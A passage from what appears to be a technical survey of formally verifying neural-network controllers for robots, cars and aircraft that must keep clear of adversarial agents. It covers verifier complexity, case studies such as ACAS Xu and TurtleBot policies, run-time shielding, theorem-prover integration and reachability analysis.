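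Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, prove that the general problem is NP-complete. Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which names three conditions and is satisfied if at least one of them holds. The question is whether some assignment satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

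1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

Each clause equals 1 if any of its three conditions holds and 0 otherwise. A final layer adds up the clauses, and a few more units force the inputs close to 0 or 1. The sum can reach the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every such puzzle quickly. No known algorithm can do this, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

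NP-completeness also requires that a proposed counterexample be quick to check. Running the network on it is enough, provided the input does not need numbers too long to write down. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies the required bound on their length. An earlier version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), shows that the problem remains hard for networks with just one layer.

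These results concern worst-case networks, and trained networks are often much easier to check. Katz and colleagues often found that once their program had split about a tenth of the ReLUs into cases, the bounds fixed all the others as active or inactive.

### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tried their program on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They proved that none of the 42 networks they checked ever reports "clear of conflict" for certain ranges of intruders directly ahead. Checking a property about slow, distant intruders took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. It also found that one network was inconsistent with the table it was meant to reproduce.

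The same networks are still a standard test. The 2026 competition included 186 queries about them and allowed 116 seconds for each, whereas some of the original checks had taken days or never finished.

However, these proofs do not rule out collisions, as Bak and Tran's search showed. The networks also did not become the approved system. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review by Katz, Moss and colleagues (a different Katz), reports that the ACAS X logic regulators accepted comes from dynamic programming.

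Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, correct the network's mistakes instead of proving that it makes none. They run a network on every entry of the original table and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. Their best networks get at least 97 per cent of the entries right, so the list of corrections is short and the system fits on existing aircraft computers.

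The guarantee covers only the points in the table. A robot using this method would have to round its inputs to those points, or its behaviour between them would be unchecked. The spike described above is zero at both 1.50 and 1.51 m, so a table with one entry per centimetre would miss it. The method also needs a trustworthy table to compare the network with, and in the running example, producing that table requires solving the game on a grid first.

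### Choosing among 780 robot policies

Amir and colleagues used a verifier to check learned policies for the TurtleBot 3, a small wheeled robot that many laboratories use. Each policy received seven laser distance readings and the direction and distance of the target, then chose whether to move forward, turn left or turn right. The networks had two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs. The team trained 780 of them, 260 with each of three reinforcement learning algorithms, and kept only policies that reached the target in at least 96 per cent of training runs.

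The check covered six faults. Three were single-step collisions, in which the robot drives into an obstacle although another direction is free. The other three were endless loops, in which it turns on the spot.

Of the 780 policies, 752 had at least one of the collision faults, and 778 had at least one of the six faults. Both policies that passed were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Tests on a real robot confirmed that policies the verifier had rejected misbehaved.

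The verifier found 2,126 collision faults. Gradient attacks, which need less computation and follow the network's slope toward a bad output, found 1,421. A team relying on these attacks would have judged a third of the faulty cases safe.

Verification could also rank the safe policies. By repeating a query with different distances, the team found how close an obstacle ahead could be before each policy would no longer move forward. One of the two safe policies needed twice as much room as the other, so it is the worse choice in a tight space. A similar search would show that the second of the hand-worked policies is overly cautious.

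More training did not always help. In several cases a policy satisfied one of the loop properties and then lost it after further training.

The single-step queries usually took seconds. To check for a full circle of twelve turns, the verifier had to analyse twelve linked copies of the network, with 384 ReLUs in total. These queries usually took hours, and many hit the 12-hour limit.

### Checking a policy around the states it visits

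A team can check small neighbourhoods of the states the robot actually reaches instead of all inputs. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*. They trained policies on a simulated TurtleBot 3, with a penalty aimed at the worst runs rather than the average one. The networks had a hidden dimension of 26 because the verification bounds loosen as a network grows.

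For each recorded state, their program proves bounds on the forward speed and turning rate that the network could command if every input were off by up to 0.01. It then simulates nine commands from within those bounds to check whether any of them causes a collision with an obstacle during the next control interval. As He and colleagues say, this second step is a test, not a proof, because an untested command within the bounds could still cause a collision.

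The best policy passed the check at 99.1 per cent of visited states. The check also showed that a rival policy with a lower average cost passed at fewer states.

A policy with a high share of safe states can still collide often. In 500 trials on a real Clearpath Jackal robot, 99.2 per cent of the states passed, yet 8 per cent of the trials ended in a collision. In simulation a run had roughly 90 states, so even a pass rate of 99.1 per cent means nearly one failed state per run on average. The pass rate is useful for comparing policies, but it cannot establish that a policy keeps the minimum separation.

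### A small module behind a large model

All the networks so far are tiny by current standards. A robot that follows spoken instructions may rely on a model with hundreds of millions of weights, far more than any verifier can handle. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, avoid this limit with an architecture called FEARL. The large model interprets the camera image and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also reads simple safety sensors, such as laser rangefinders, and it alone chooses the robot's action.

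The verifier examines only the small network and covers every value in the range of the large model's outputs. In the certified region, the chosen action is therefore acceptable whatever the large model outputs, even if those outputs misrepresent the scene. Outside that region, a run-time shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. Corsi and colleagues call this combination verification-guided shielding.

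| Task | Certified share of inputs | Steps the shield overrode | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

Up to 2.7 per cent of runs broke a safety rule without the shield, and none did with it. Verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes. The shield's overrides sometimes lowered the success rate. The off-the-shelf model's rate fell by 12 points, although the shield changed only about one step in ninety.

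On a real robot, the policy had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield on, and a collision rate of 27.8 per cent with it off. However, 18 runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of about 15 per cent.

Corsi and colleagues express the certified shares as proportions of the whole input domain, but in the outdoor task the rules forbid no action in three quarters of that domain. The uncertified 17.3 per cent could therefore be more than two thirds of the remaining quarter, where an unsafe action is possible.

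The certificate is also probabilistic, because the verifier samples points. Its settings aim for 99.99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume is unsafe. The shield does not check actions in the certified volume. This matters little if the unsafe points and the robot's visits are both spread evenly, but an adversary who found an unsafe patch could lead the robot back to it repeatedly.

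Skipping the shield makes sense when each check takes a lot of computation. In the running example, the shield is a single formula, so a team should leave it on everywhere and use verification to learn how often it will have to intervene.

### Obstacles that move

All the robot studies above check rules designed for walls. FEARL's indoor rule forbids driving forward when the lasers detect something within 0.2 m. The simulated robot moves at most 0.063 m in one 0.25-second step, so 0.2 m is enough for a fixed obstacle. But the adversary in the running example covers another 0.15 m in that time, so together they can close the whole 0.2 m gap. The simulated robot also has no reverse action, so it could not back away even if the rule required it.

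The remedy is to check a different property, which is possible because the verifier accepts linear conditions from any source. The term 2.6 − 2d already includes the adversary's speed, and FEARL's small network could take the gap as one of its safety inputs and output a radial speed. Checking one step then covers any adversary within the speed limit. Checking longer sequences requires either linking copies of the network, which soon becomes too slow, or an argument by induction.

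### Real numbers and running code

A verifier normally reasons about exact real numbers, while the robot's computer rounds after each operation. At a gap of exactly 1.4 m, the first hand-worked policy meets the condition with no margin, so a rounding error could make it fail. Proving the slightly stronger condition N(d) ≥ 2.61 − 2d allows for errors of up to 0.01 m/s in the command, which change the next gap by at most 5 mm. Someone still has to show that the deployed code keeps its error within that limit.

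For some networks, a proof about the ideal network, computed in exact arithmetic, does not hold for the deployed one. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, which parallel hardware can change. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. An attacker could build a network that passes verification and misbehaves only on particular hardware. Running the verifier with greater precision would not reveal this, because it would still be analysing the ideal network.

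Verifiers also round numbers. The 2017 program used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and its developers say that their safeguards do not guarantee a correct answer. Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so in principle two tools could both score by giving opposite answers about the same property. The new rules require the input to satisfy its limits exactly and the output to be tested with one fixed version of the software that runs the network. Under these rules, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. A team with a lot at stake should run two independent verifiers, or one whose proof another program can check.

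*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second option. It defines networks in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and uses the same definition to run a network and to check the bounds that outside verifiers report. The proof does not cover code for graphics processors.

They also warn about more ordinary mistakes in converting a trained network into the file that a verifier reads. Suppose the robot's software divides the gap by 10 before passing it to the network, but the team forgets to include this step in the query. The verifier may then prove the condition for a policy that the robot never runs.

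## Extending a network check to a proof for unlimited time

A network check covers one command at a time. To conclude that the robot keeps its separation for as long as it runs, a team needs a property ψ of single commands that is strong enough to carry the robot safely from each period into the next. The proof then has two parts:

- Every controller with property ψ keeps the system safe for ever.
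- This particular network has property ψ.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the argument as

ψ(N) and, for every controller f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

N is the network, S the ordinary software around it, W the physical world and Φ the safety requirement. The statement about every controller doesn't involve the network's weights, so people can prove it with ordinary mathematics and reuse the proof after retraining the network. A network verifier can check the statement ψ(N) because it involves neither motion nor time.

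### Completing the running example

In the running example, ψ is the one-step condition that, at every gap d of at least 1.0 m, the controller commands a speed of at least 2.6 − 2d away from the adversary. The second hand-worked policy, N(d) = 1 − ReLU(d − 1.5) clipped to [−1, 1], satisfies ψ.

The adversarial claim for a network then follows by induction. If a period starts with a gap of at least 1.0 m, a command that meets the one-step condition keeps the gap at 1.0 m or more until the next command. The next period therefore also starts with a gap of at least 1.0 m, and so does every later one.

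The proof uses these assumptions:

- **Open floor.** The robot really moves at the commanded velocity. A wall behind it would stop the retreat.
- **One adversary.** Backing away from one agent can take the robot toward another.
- **Exact sensing.** ψ concerns the true gap and direction, but the network receives measured ones.
- **The speed limit.** The condition allows for an adversary that moves at up to 0.6 m/s.
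- **Prompt, regular control.** Each command takes effect at once and lasts at most 0.5 s.

For this policy, two of the assumptions can be relaxed. Suppose the adversary's measured position is wrong by up to 0.2 m. At true gaps up to 1.3 m, the measured gap is at most 1.5 m, so the policy commands full retreat. The retreat direction is off by at most 11.5 degrees, so the robot still moves away from the adversary at 0.98 m/s or more, while ψ requires at most 0.6 m/s. Between 1.3 and 2.3 m, standing still would be enough, and the policy never moves the robot closer. Beyond 2.3 m, any command is acceptable, so the induction still works.

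With exact sensing, the policy also tolerates a faster adversary. If the adversary's top speed is V, the condition becomes N(d) ≥ V + 2 − 2d, which the policy satisfies for every V up to 1.0 m/s. The proof has this slack because the policy is cautious, which also makes the policy awkward in a tight space.

The network needs to satisfy ψ only inside the invariant. At a gap of 0.7 m, ψ would require a retreat at 1.2 m/s, which is faster than the robot can retreat, but the induction shows that the gap never gets that small.

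### Deriving the property from a verified model

Once the robot has inertia, ψ is easy to get wrong when working it out by hand. Teuber and colleagues instead derive it from a model already proved safe in differential dynamic logic, the logic behind the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The logic describes a system as a program that mixes instructions with differential equations. An instruction may pick any value, and a test then discards the runs in which that value breaks a rule. This is a natural way to describe an adversary, and it also describes a controller about which nothing is known except the rule it obeys.

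For the running example with both agents on a line, the program has these parts.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Controller | Picks any speed r away from the adversary with d + T(r − V_A) ≥ D |
| Adversary | Picks any approach speed w up to V_A, as often as it likes |
| Motion | Changes d at the rate r − w, for at most T before the next command |
| Loop | Repeats all this any number of times |

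The theorem is that if d ≥ D at the start, then d ≥ D after every possible run. The loop can repeat any number of times, so the theorem holds for unlimited time.

ModelPlex, the method that turns a proved model into a run-time monitor, extracts a formula for the commands the model allows. Teuber and colleagues use the same formula as ψ in their method, VerSAILLE. A verifier then checks whether any state inside the invariant leads the network to a command that violates the formula. In the running example, this reproduces the query d ≥ 1 and N(d) < 2.6 − 2d.

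If the verifier finds no such state, their theorem transfers the model's guarantee to the network. Each of the network's commands is one that the model's controller could have picked, so every run of the real system is among the runs already proved safe. To make this precise, they write the network as a program in the same logic that picks any output, then discards the run unless the network would compute that output. The theorem also covers networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, but their software handles only ReLU networks.

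### Checking a nonlinear property

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so for most vehicles ψ is not linear. Standard verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which breaks a nonlinear query into linear ones.

Mosaic first encloses each curved constraint between simpler bounds. The running example's robot needs s²/4 metres to stop from a speed of s m/s. A crude upper bound on this distance is 0.0625 m for speeds up to 0.5 m/s and 0.25 m for speeds from 0.5 to 1.0 m/s. At 0.6 m/s the robot needs 0.09 m, so a network that left 0.15 m would be safe, but a check that used only this bound would require 0.25 m and report a violation.

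Next, Mosaic divides the inputs into non-overlapping tiles, each with its own linear query, and passes the queries to an ordinary verifier. For one of the aircraft networks described below, Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries, while expanding the whole formula into separate cases could have produced up to 39 trillion combinations.

The last step removes false alarms. The verifier returns regions of counterexamples. Because the network is a single linear function within each region, a solver for polynomial formulas can test the original nonlinear condition with only the network's few inputs as unknowns. Mosaic therefore reports a violation if and only if one exists.

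### What the method found in trained networks

In the simplest case, one car follows another that drives at constant speed. Teuber and colleagues trained one network with two layers of 64 ReLUs and another with four, and each analysis took between 47 seconds and five minutes. The larger network output an unsafe action for about 3 per cent of its inputs. In two rounds of retraining, about 13 per cent of runs started inside the counterexample regions. Afterwards, the only unsafe inputs left were at very small distances, where an emergency brake can take over. The final guarantee holds for a trip of any length but does not cover a front car that brakes.

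A second case, an airship avoiding obstacles in gusty wind, is closer to an adversarial problem because the model allows any sequence of gusts within limits. The trained network flew 30,000 steps in random wind without a crash, but verification showed that particular sequences of gusts could make it act unsafely in large parts of its input space. An adversary would look for these sequences, which random wind almost never produces.

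The main case study was a set of networks for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft. Each has six layers of 45 ReLUs and advises the pilot to climb, descend or do neither. The previous advisory determines which network is used. Teuber and colleagues reused a published safety proof for ACAS X and checked eight networks against it for intruders in level flight. The checks covered height differences up to 8,000 feet and times to conflict from 6 to 40 seconds.

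| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | Safe | None | 0.28 h |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h |
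| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h |

In one counterexample, the aircraft is climbing on an earlier advisory when the network's advisory changes to descend. Six seconds later the two aircraft are dangerously close. The first counterexample for each unsafe network took between 2 and 84 minutes to find, and most of the time in the table went into listing every unsafe region.

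The two positive results do not cover the "clear of conflict" advisory, and a flight that begins under a safe network can switch to an unsafe one at the next advisory. The results also assume that the intruder flies level. When Teuber and colleagues let it climb or descend, they found counterexamples for both networks, so neither can be proved safe against an adversarial intruder.

### A highway with one other car

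Prebet and colleagues gave the other agent more freedom. In their 2025 model of a single-lane road, the other car may change its acceleration at any moment, including between two decisions of the controlled car. Their assumptions are that

- neither car reverses or exceeds a common speed limit,
- the other car's acceleration and braking stay within known limits,
- the controlled car can always brake and accelerate with at least a known minimum force, and
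- it makes a decision at least every T seconds.

When one car follows another, the worst the front car can do is brake as hard as possible. The controlled car must therefore be able to stop behind the point where the front car would stop. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s, the front car can brake at 5 m/s², and the controlled car is guaranteed only 4 m/s². They need 40 m and 50 m to stop, so the controlled car must start braking while the gap is at least 10 m. If it holds its speed for half a second before braking, the gap must be at least 20 m.

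KeYmaera X checked the unlimited-time proof and a matching one for a car driving ahead of another. Without the assumption about reversing, a stopped car would be exposed in the same way as a robot with only passive safety. The proof also considers only one other car at a time, so it doesn't cover cases where a car close in front may require braking while another close behind requires acceleration.

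This theorem covers every controller that obeys the derived rule, but neither of the networks that Prebet and colleagues trained obeyed it. Checking the first network took 3.6 hours and produced 14,917 counterexample regions. They ran simulations from those regions and found 538 crashes with an ordinary simulated driver in front and 3,593 with a front car that braked hard. Braking would have prevented all 538 crashes in the first group.

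They then made the front car brake hard at random during training and reduced the network to two layers of 16 units. The new network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car. Verification still found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations started from them produced 8,713 such crashes, in situations the tests had missed.

The proved rule worked as a run-time safeguard. The first network crashed in 99.6 per cent of 1,000 runs behind a hard-braking car. It never crashed with either a monitor that overruled unsafe actions or a shield that restricted it to safe ones.

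### An intruder that steers to intercept

The published case closest to a robot with a pursuer is *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues, 2021), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. It studies a learned controller for an aircraft whose opponent manoeuvres to hit it.

*Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021), a laboratory overview by the same eight people, explains the project's motive. They had previously built a verified fallback controller for avoiding collisions. They recognized that a fallback and the main controller can work against each other until the vehicle makes no progress, so they looked for guarantees about the network itself.

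In the simulation, two aircraft fly toward each other in a vertical plane at equal, constant horizontal speed, and each chooses a vertical acceleration at every time step. The controlled aircraft can accelerate at up to 0.2 pixels per second squared in either direction, and the intruder at up to 0.15. If both start with the same vertical speed and the controlled aircraft climbs as hard as it can, it gains at least 0.025 t² pixels of height on the intruder in t seconds, or 10 pixels in 20 seconds. Like the robot's higher speed in the running example, this advantage guarantees an escape only if enough time is left.

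The controller is a network with two hidden layers of 16 units. Each unit clips its value to a fixed range, so the network is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network. The team trained it by reinforcement learning to avoid the intruder while changing altitude as little as possible.

Genin and colleagues sort the states by what the controlled aircraft can still do against the worst intruder.

| State | Meaning |
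|---|---|
| Safeable | Whatever the aircraft does now, it can still avoid the intruder at the next step |
| Critical | It can still avoid the intruder at the next step, but only if it acts correctly now |
| Unsafe | No action now can guarantee that it avoids the intruder at the next step |
| Fail | A collision is unavoidable or already happening |

In the running example, gaps of 1.8 m or more are safeable and gaps from 1.0 to 1.8 m are critical. If a network acts correctly in every critical state, the aircraft can never move from a safeable or critical state into an unsafe one. The proof is by induction, like the one above, and the verifier only needs to check the critical states. The encounter ends when the aircraft have passed each other, so the result would cover one pass, not an endless pursuit.

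To test whether an action is correct, the team computed two limits on the relative vertical acceleration, one for letting the intruder pass safely above and the other for below. The action must respect one of them, whatever the intruder does. Because the limits are nonlinear, the team replaced them with conservative constants on each cell of a grid, then used Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, to check the network cell by cell.

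The grid had 23.2 million cells, covering relative altitude, relative vertical velocity and the time until the aircraft meet. Of these, 185,000, or less than 1 per cent, were critical. The solver proved the network safe in 21,400 critical cells, or 12 per cent. The team found an actual counterexample in more than 90 per cent of the other critical cells, so the network failed, and the cautious approximation can explain only a small part of the unproved cells.

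Genin said in the talk *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* that the method can guarantee safety for a large subset of the state space. This claim fits the method better than it fits this network, because a flight can pass from a non-critical cell, where no single command does lasting harm, into a critical cell where the network chooses wrongly. Only 9.9 per cent of randomly sampled encounters reached a critical cell, but that gives little assurance against an intruder that tries to steer the aircraft into one.

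The work shows that a formal check can handle a manoeuvring opponent, at least with a small network and three state variables. Extending it will be harder. When Teuber and colleagues applied the same technique to their larger car-following network, the solver had not finished after 50 hours, whereas Mosaic took 87 seconds. They could not compare the methods on the interception problem because Genin's team had not published the network, the exact formulas or the running times. A promising next step would be to retrain an interception controller using its counterexamples, as Teuber and colleagues did with their car-following controller, and check it with Mosaic.

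### Joining the two proofs

Two correct proofs can lead to a false conclusion if they describe slightly different systems. Suppose one proof verifies the network against 2.6 − 2d, which assumes a control period of 0.5 s, and the other shows that a robot with a period of 1 s is safe under the correct condition for that period. At a gap of 1.5 m, the verified network may command an approach at 0.4 m/s. If the robot holds that command for a full second and the adversary approaches at 0.6 m/s, the gap falls to 0.5 m.

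Prebet and colleagues found such a mismatch in the agents supplied with the highway simulator. The agents' "brake" action lowered a target speed instead of applying the brakes, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15. They had to train new networks with a different action setting before their proof applied. The simulator also calculated motion in steps so coarse that it showed a few crashes the proof rules out, which disappeared with finer steps.

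Daggitt and colleagues point out that the earlier work with VerSAILLE joined its two parts by hand, on paper. Their software, Vehicle, removes that step. A developer writes ψ once in a small specification language, and Vehicle translates it into a training objective, queries for the network verifier Marabou, and a statement for a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof). The 2026 version supports four proof assistants: Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle/HOL, Agda and Imandra.

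Inside the proof assistant, the network is a function with no visible contents, and the proof may assume that it satisfies ψ. This avoids loading millions of weights into software that was not designed for them. Agda and Rocq can also use Vehicle to check that the network file is still the one that passed verification, which would reveal if the network had been retrained but not verified again. The Isabelle and Imandra versions do not yet offer this check.

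The proof assistant does not recheck the network verifier's answer. If that answer is wrong, as verification competitions show still happens, the final proof rests on a false assumption. Users also have to trust Vehicle's translation, which Daggitt and colleagues consider a small risk because the language is so simple. A proof assistant cannot check whether the model of the world is right. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) notes that Lean, another proof assistant, checks theorems but guarantees nothing about definitions.

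One of the two case studies for Vehicle models a car that must stay on a straight road in a crosswind. Neither case study contains a pursuing agent. In each time step the wind may change arbitrarily by up to 1 unit, and the position sensor may be off by up to 0.25. The network takes the new sensor value x₀ and the previous value x₁, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The property to verify is that the output differs from x₁ − 2x₀ by less than 1.25 when both sensor values lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

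Substituting this into the equations of motion cancels the car's old position and velocity. Its next distance from the centre line is less than 3, the sum of the limits on the change in wind (1), the sensor errors (0.5 and 0.25) and the network's deviation (1.25). The next reading is then within 3.25, where the network check applies again, so the induction continues. Daggitt and colleagues completed the proof in all four systems. The wind can vary as freely within its limits as an adversary would, but unlike a moving agent, it cannot follow the car.

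The other case study is a medical device that sets doses of the antibiotic vancomycin based on five measurements of the patient. Its proof, about 1,200 lines of Rocq, covers continuous change over unlimited time and involves no other agent.

The running example would fit into Vehicle easily, since its ψ is linear and its induction is shorter than the one in the crosswind example. A robot with inertia would be harder, because braking distances make ψ nonlinear and Marabou accepts only linear conditions. Its proof would need both Vehicle's way of joining proofs and a verifier like the one Teuber and colleagues built.

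## Computing where the robot and the other agent can end up

The unlimited-time proofs in the previous section require someone to first find a suitable property of single commands. If nobody can find one, a program can compute which states the closed loop can reach and check whether any of them violates the separation requirement.

### Moving a set of states forward

A forward analysis starts with a set of possible states and bounds the commands that the network could issue anywhere in that set. It then computes where those commands and every motion open to the adversary could lead, encloses the result in a simple shape such as a box, and repeats the process from that shape. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how software that bounds a network's outputs can compute these enclosures by treating the network and the robot's motion as one calculation.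 Each enclosure contains every state that can occur at that step, but it may also contain states that can't. If no enclosure up to some time touches a forbidden state, the robot keeps the minimum separation until then.

The second hand-worked policy retreats at 1.0 m/s at gaps up to 1.5 m and more slowly at larger gaps. Both agents move on a line, the adversary at up to 0.6 m/s in either direction, and the gap starts between 1.0 and 1.2 m.

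| Time | True range of gaps | Enclosure from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.0 to 1.2 m | 1.0 to 1.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.2 to 2.0 m | 1.2 to 2.0 m |
| 1.0 s | 1.4 to 2.55 m | 1.15 to 2.8 m |
| 1.5 s | 1.6 to 2.83 m | 0.7 to 3.6 m |

The last column comes from bounding the gap and the command separately. Separate bounds allow the smallest gap to occur together with the weakest retreat, as the interval bounds on single commands do. After 1.5 s the enclosure contains gaps of 0.7 m, so the check fails, even though the true gap never falls below 1.0 m.

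Enclosing the reachable set in a simple shape adds further error. If a square turns by 45 degrees, an upright box around it must be 1.4 times as wide. After ten such turns, with a new box drawn around the previous one each time, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) discuss this compounding error, known as the wrapping effect, in *OVERT*. Manganaris and colleagues report that early closed-loop methods often produced very loose enclosures.

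One remedy is to cut the starting set into small pieces and follow each separately, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables. Another is to bound several steps together, keeping the formulas that link them. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the choice as analysing a single step T times or analysing T linked copies of the system at once. The linked copies can give tighter bounds but need more computation.

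In the example, bounding the gap and the robot's movement as a single function is enough to get the true ranges in the table, which eventually settle between 1.9 and 3.1 m. It also gives an invariant, because every gap from 1.0 to 3.1 m leads to a gap between 1.2 and 3.1 m one period later. A forward analysis can therefore prove permanent separation if it finds a set that maps into itself.

### Passing on the left and on the right

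Forward analysis has particular trouble with robots that avoid obstacles well. Suppose a robot starts 4 m in front of a post, at most 10 cm to either side of the centre line, and passes 1.5 m to the left of the post if it starts left of the line and 1.5 m to the right if it starts right of it. Most tools enclose the reachable states in a convex shape, meaning one without dents or holes. Any convex shape that contains the states on both sides of the post also contains the post, so the tool cannot rule out a collision.

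Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024), in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, showed this with a learned policy that steers around a stationary agent. None of their simulated runs hit the agent, but the forward sets overlapped it.

Cutting the starting set along the centre line only partly helps. A ReLU network's commands change continuously with its inputs, so between the starts that lead left and those that lead right, there must be some from which the robot stays in front of the post. The pieces near that dividing line must be very small for their enclosures to clear the post.

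Backward analysis avoids the problem by computing the backprojection set, which contains the states that lead into a collision at the next step. If every state in this set is already a collision, no path that starts outside a collision can ever enter one, whichever side the robot passes on. Dong and colleagues proved their example safe this way.

### How ReBAR works

Dong and colleagues designed ReBAR for two moving agents, each controlled by a known network. The method works with p, the position of one agent relative to the other, because in these coordinates the collision set is a fixed region around zero. On a fixed map, the collision set would move with the agents and could be anywhere, so its backprojection set would cover the whole map.

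The exact backprojection set can have a complicated shape, so ReBAR encloses it in a polygon, one side (or facet) at a time. For each side, the program takes a direction a and solves this problem:

minimize a·p now, such that both networks choose the commands and p is in the collision set at the next step.

The search covers all joint states of the two agents within a chosen region and all measurement errors within stated limits. If the minimum of a·p is b, every relative position p that can lead to a collision satisfies a·p ≥ b. Repeating the search for several directions a gives the sides of the polygon.

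To solve the problem exactly, the program has to express each network through linear constraints. It does this with an on-off variable δ for every ReLU that could be either active or inactive. If x is the input to a ReLU and lies between l and u, then its output y = max(0, x) is the only solution of

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u δ, y ≤ x − l (1 − δ), with δ equal to 0 or 1.

The constraints force y = x when δ is 1 and y = 0 when δ is 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimization problem with good commercial solvers. ReBAR solves one for each side of the polygon.

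The pair is safe if the polygon lies inside the collision set. The proof is by induction. If two agents are not colliding now, they are outside the collision set and therefore outside the polygon, so they will not collide at the next step. The same argument applies to each later step, as long as both agents stay within the region that the program searched.

It also covers only the positions at the end of each step. In the main test, each agent can move by up to one unit along each axis in a step, and a collision means that the relative position is within one unit of zero on both axes. The relative position could go from (1.1, 0) to (0, 1.1) in a single step. Neither point counts as a collision, but halfway through the step the agents' centres are 0.78 units apart, and since each agent has a radius of 0.5, they overlap. A real robot would need a larger collision set to allow for this.

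### Two networks that learned to avoid each other

For this test, Dong and colleagues trained two networks to imitate reciprocal velocity obstacles, a 2008 method in which two agents share the work of avoiding each other. They used a million training examples from a 10 by 10 area, with goals that made the agents likely to cross paths. The mean squared error fell to 0.001, so the imitation looks good.

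ReBAR nevertheless could not verify the pair as safe everywhere. With position errors of up to 0.5 units, the polygon extended beyond the collision set, particularly where the second agent was below and to the right of the first. It also extended beyond the unsafe region found by two million random simulations. Some of that extra area may be safe, because a polygon fills in the space between unsafe points. But each side of the polygon touches at least one state from which the agents collide, within the solver's numerical tolerance. The simulations therefore missed a real failure wherever a side lies outside the unsafe region they found.

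Computing the polygon took 11.2 seconds on a desktop computer. Most of the area was still safe, so the agents can use the stored polygon as a run-time check. The check takes 1.4 milliseconds and doesn't involve the networks. If the possible relative positions do not overlap the polygon, the agents cannot collide at the next step. One step may be too little warning for a robot that needs time to brake, so ReBAR can also use the polygon as the new target and work back another step. Dong and colleagues did this for five steps.

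For larger groups, ReBAR checks each pair separately. With ten agents, whose networks had two layers of 20 units, the offline computation took about 322 seconds per pair, compared with about 202 seconds for two agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so checking them all would take about four hours on one machine, or a little over five minutes if all pairs ran in parallel. These agents had not learned to avoid each other, so the experiment measures computing time and is not an example of a safe group.

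### Replacing the known network with a free adversary

ReBAR's guarantee holds only if the other agent runs the network used in the analysis. This matters a great deal for the imitated avoidance method, because each agent relies on the other to do its share of the avoiding. A pedestrian who ignores the robot, or a person steering a machine at it, would not do that share.

The first hand-worked policy shows how important this assumption is. The policy retreats when the gap is at most 1.1 m, eases off at larger gaps, and drives at the other agent at full speed when the gap is 1.6 m or more.

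| Permitted motion | Gaps that can lead to a gap below 1.0 m one period later |
|---|---|
| The other agent stands still | Below 0.5 m |
| The other agent always approaches at 0.2 m/s | Below 0.6 m |
| The other agent moves in any way at up to 0.6 m/s | Below 0.8 m, and between 1.4 and 1.8 m |
| Both agents move in any way within their limits | Below 1.8 m |

In the first two rows, every gap is already a breach, so the backward rule proves the policy safe forever. In the third row, the gaps between 1.4 and 1.8 m are not yet breaches, so the proof fails. Working back one more period enlarges the set of unsafe gaps, since a free adversary can force a breach within two periods from any gap below 2.6 m.

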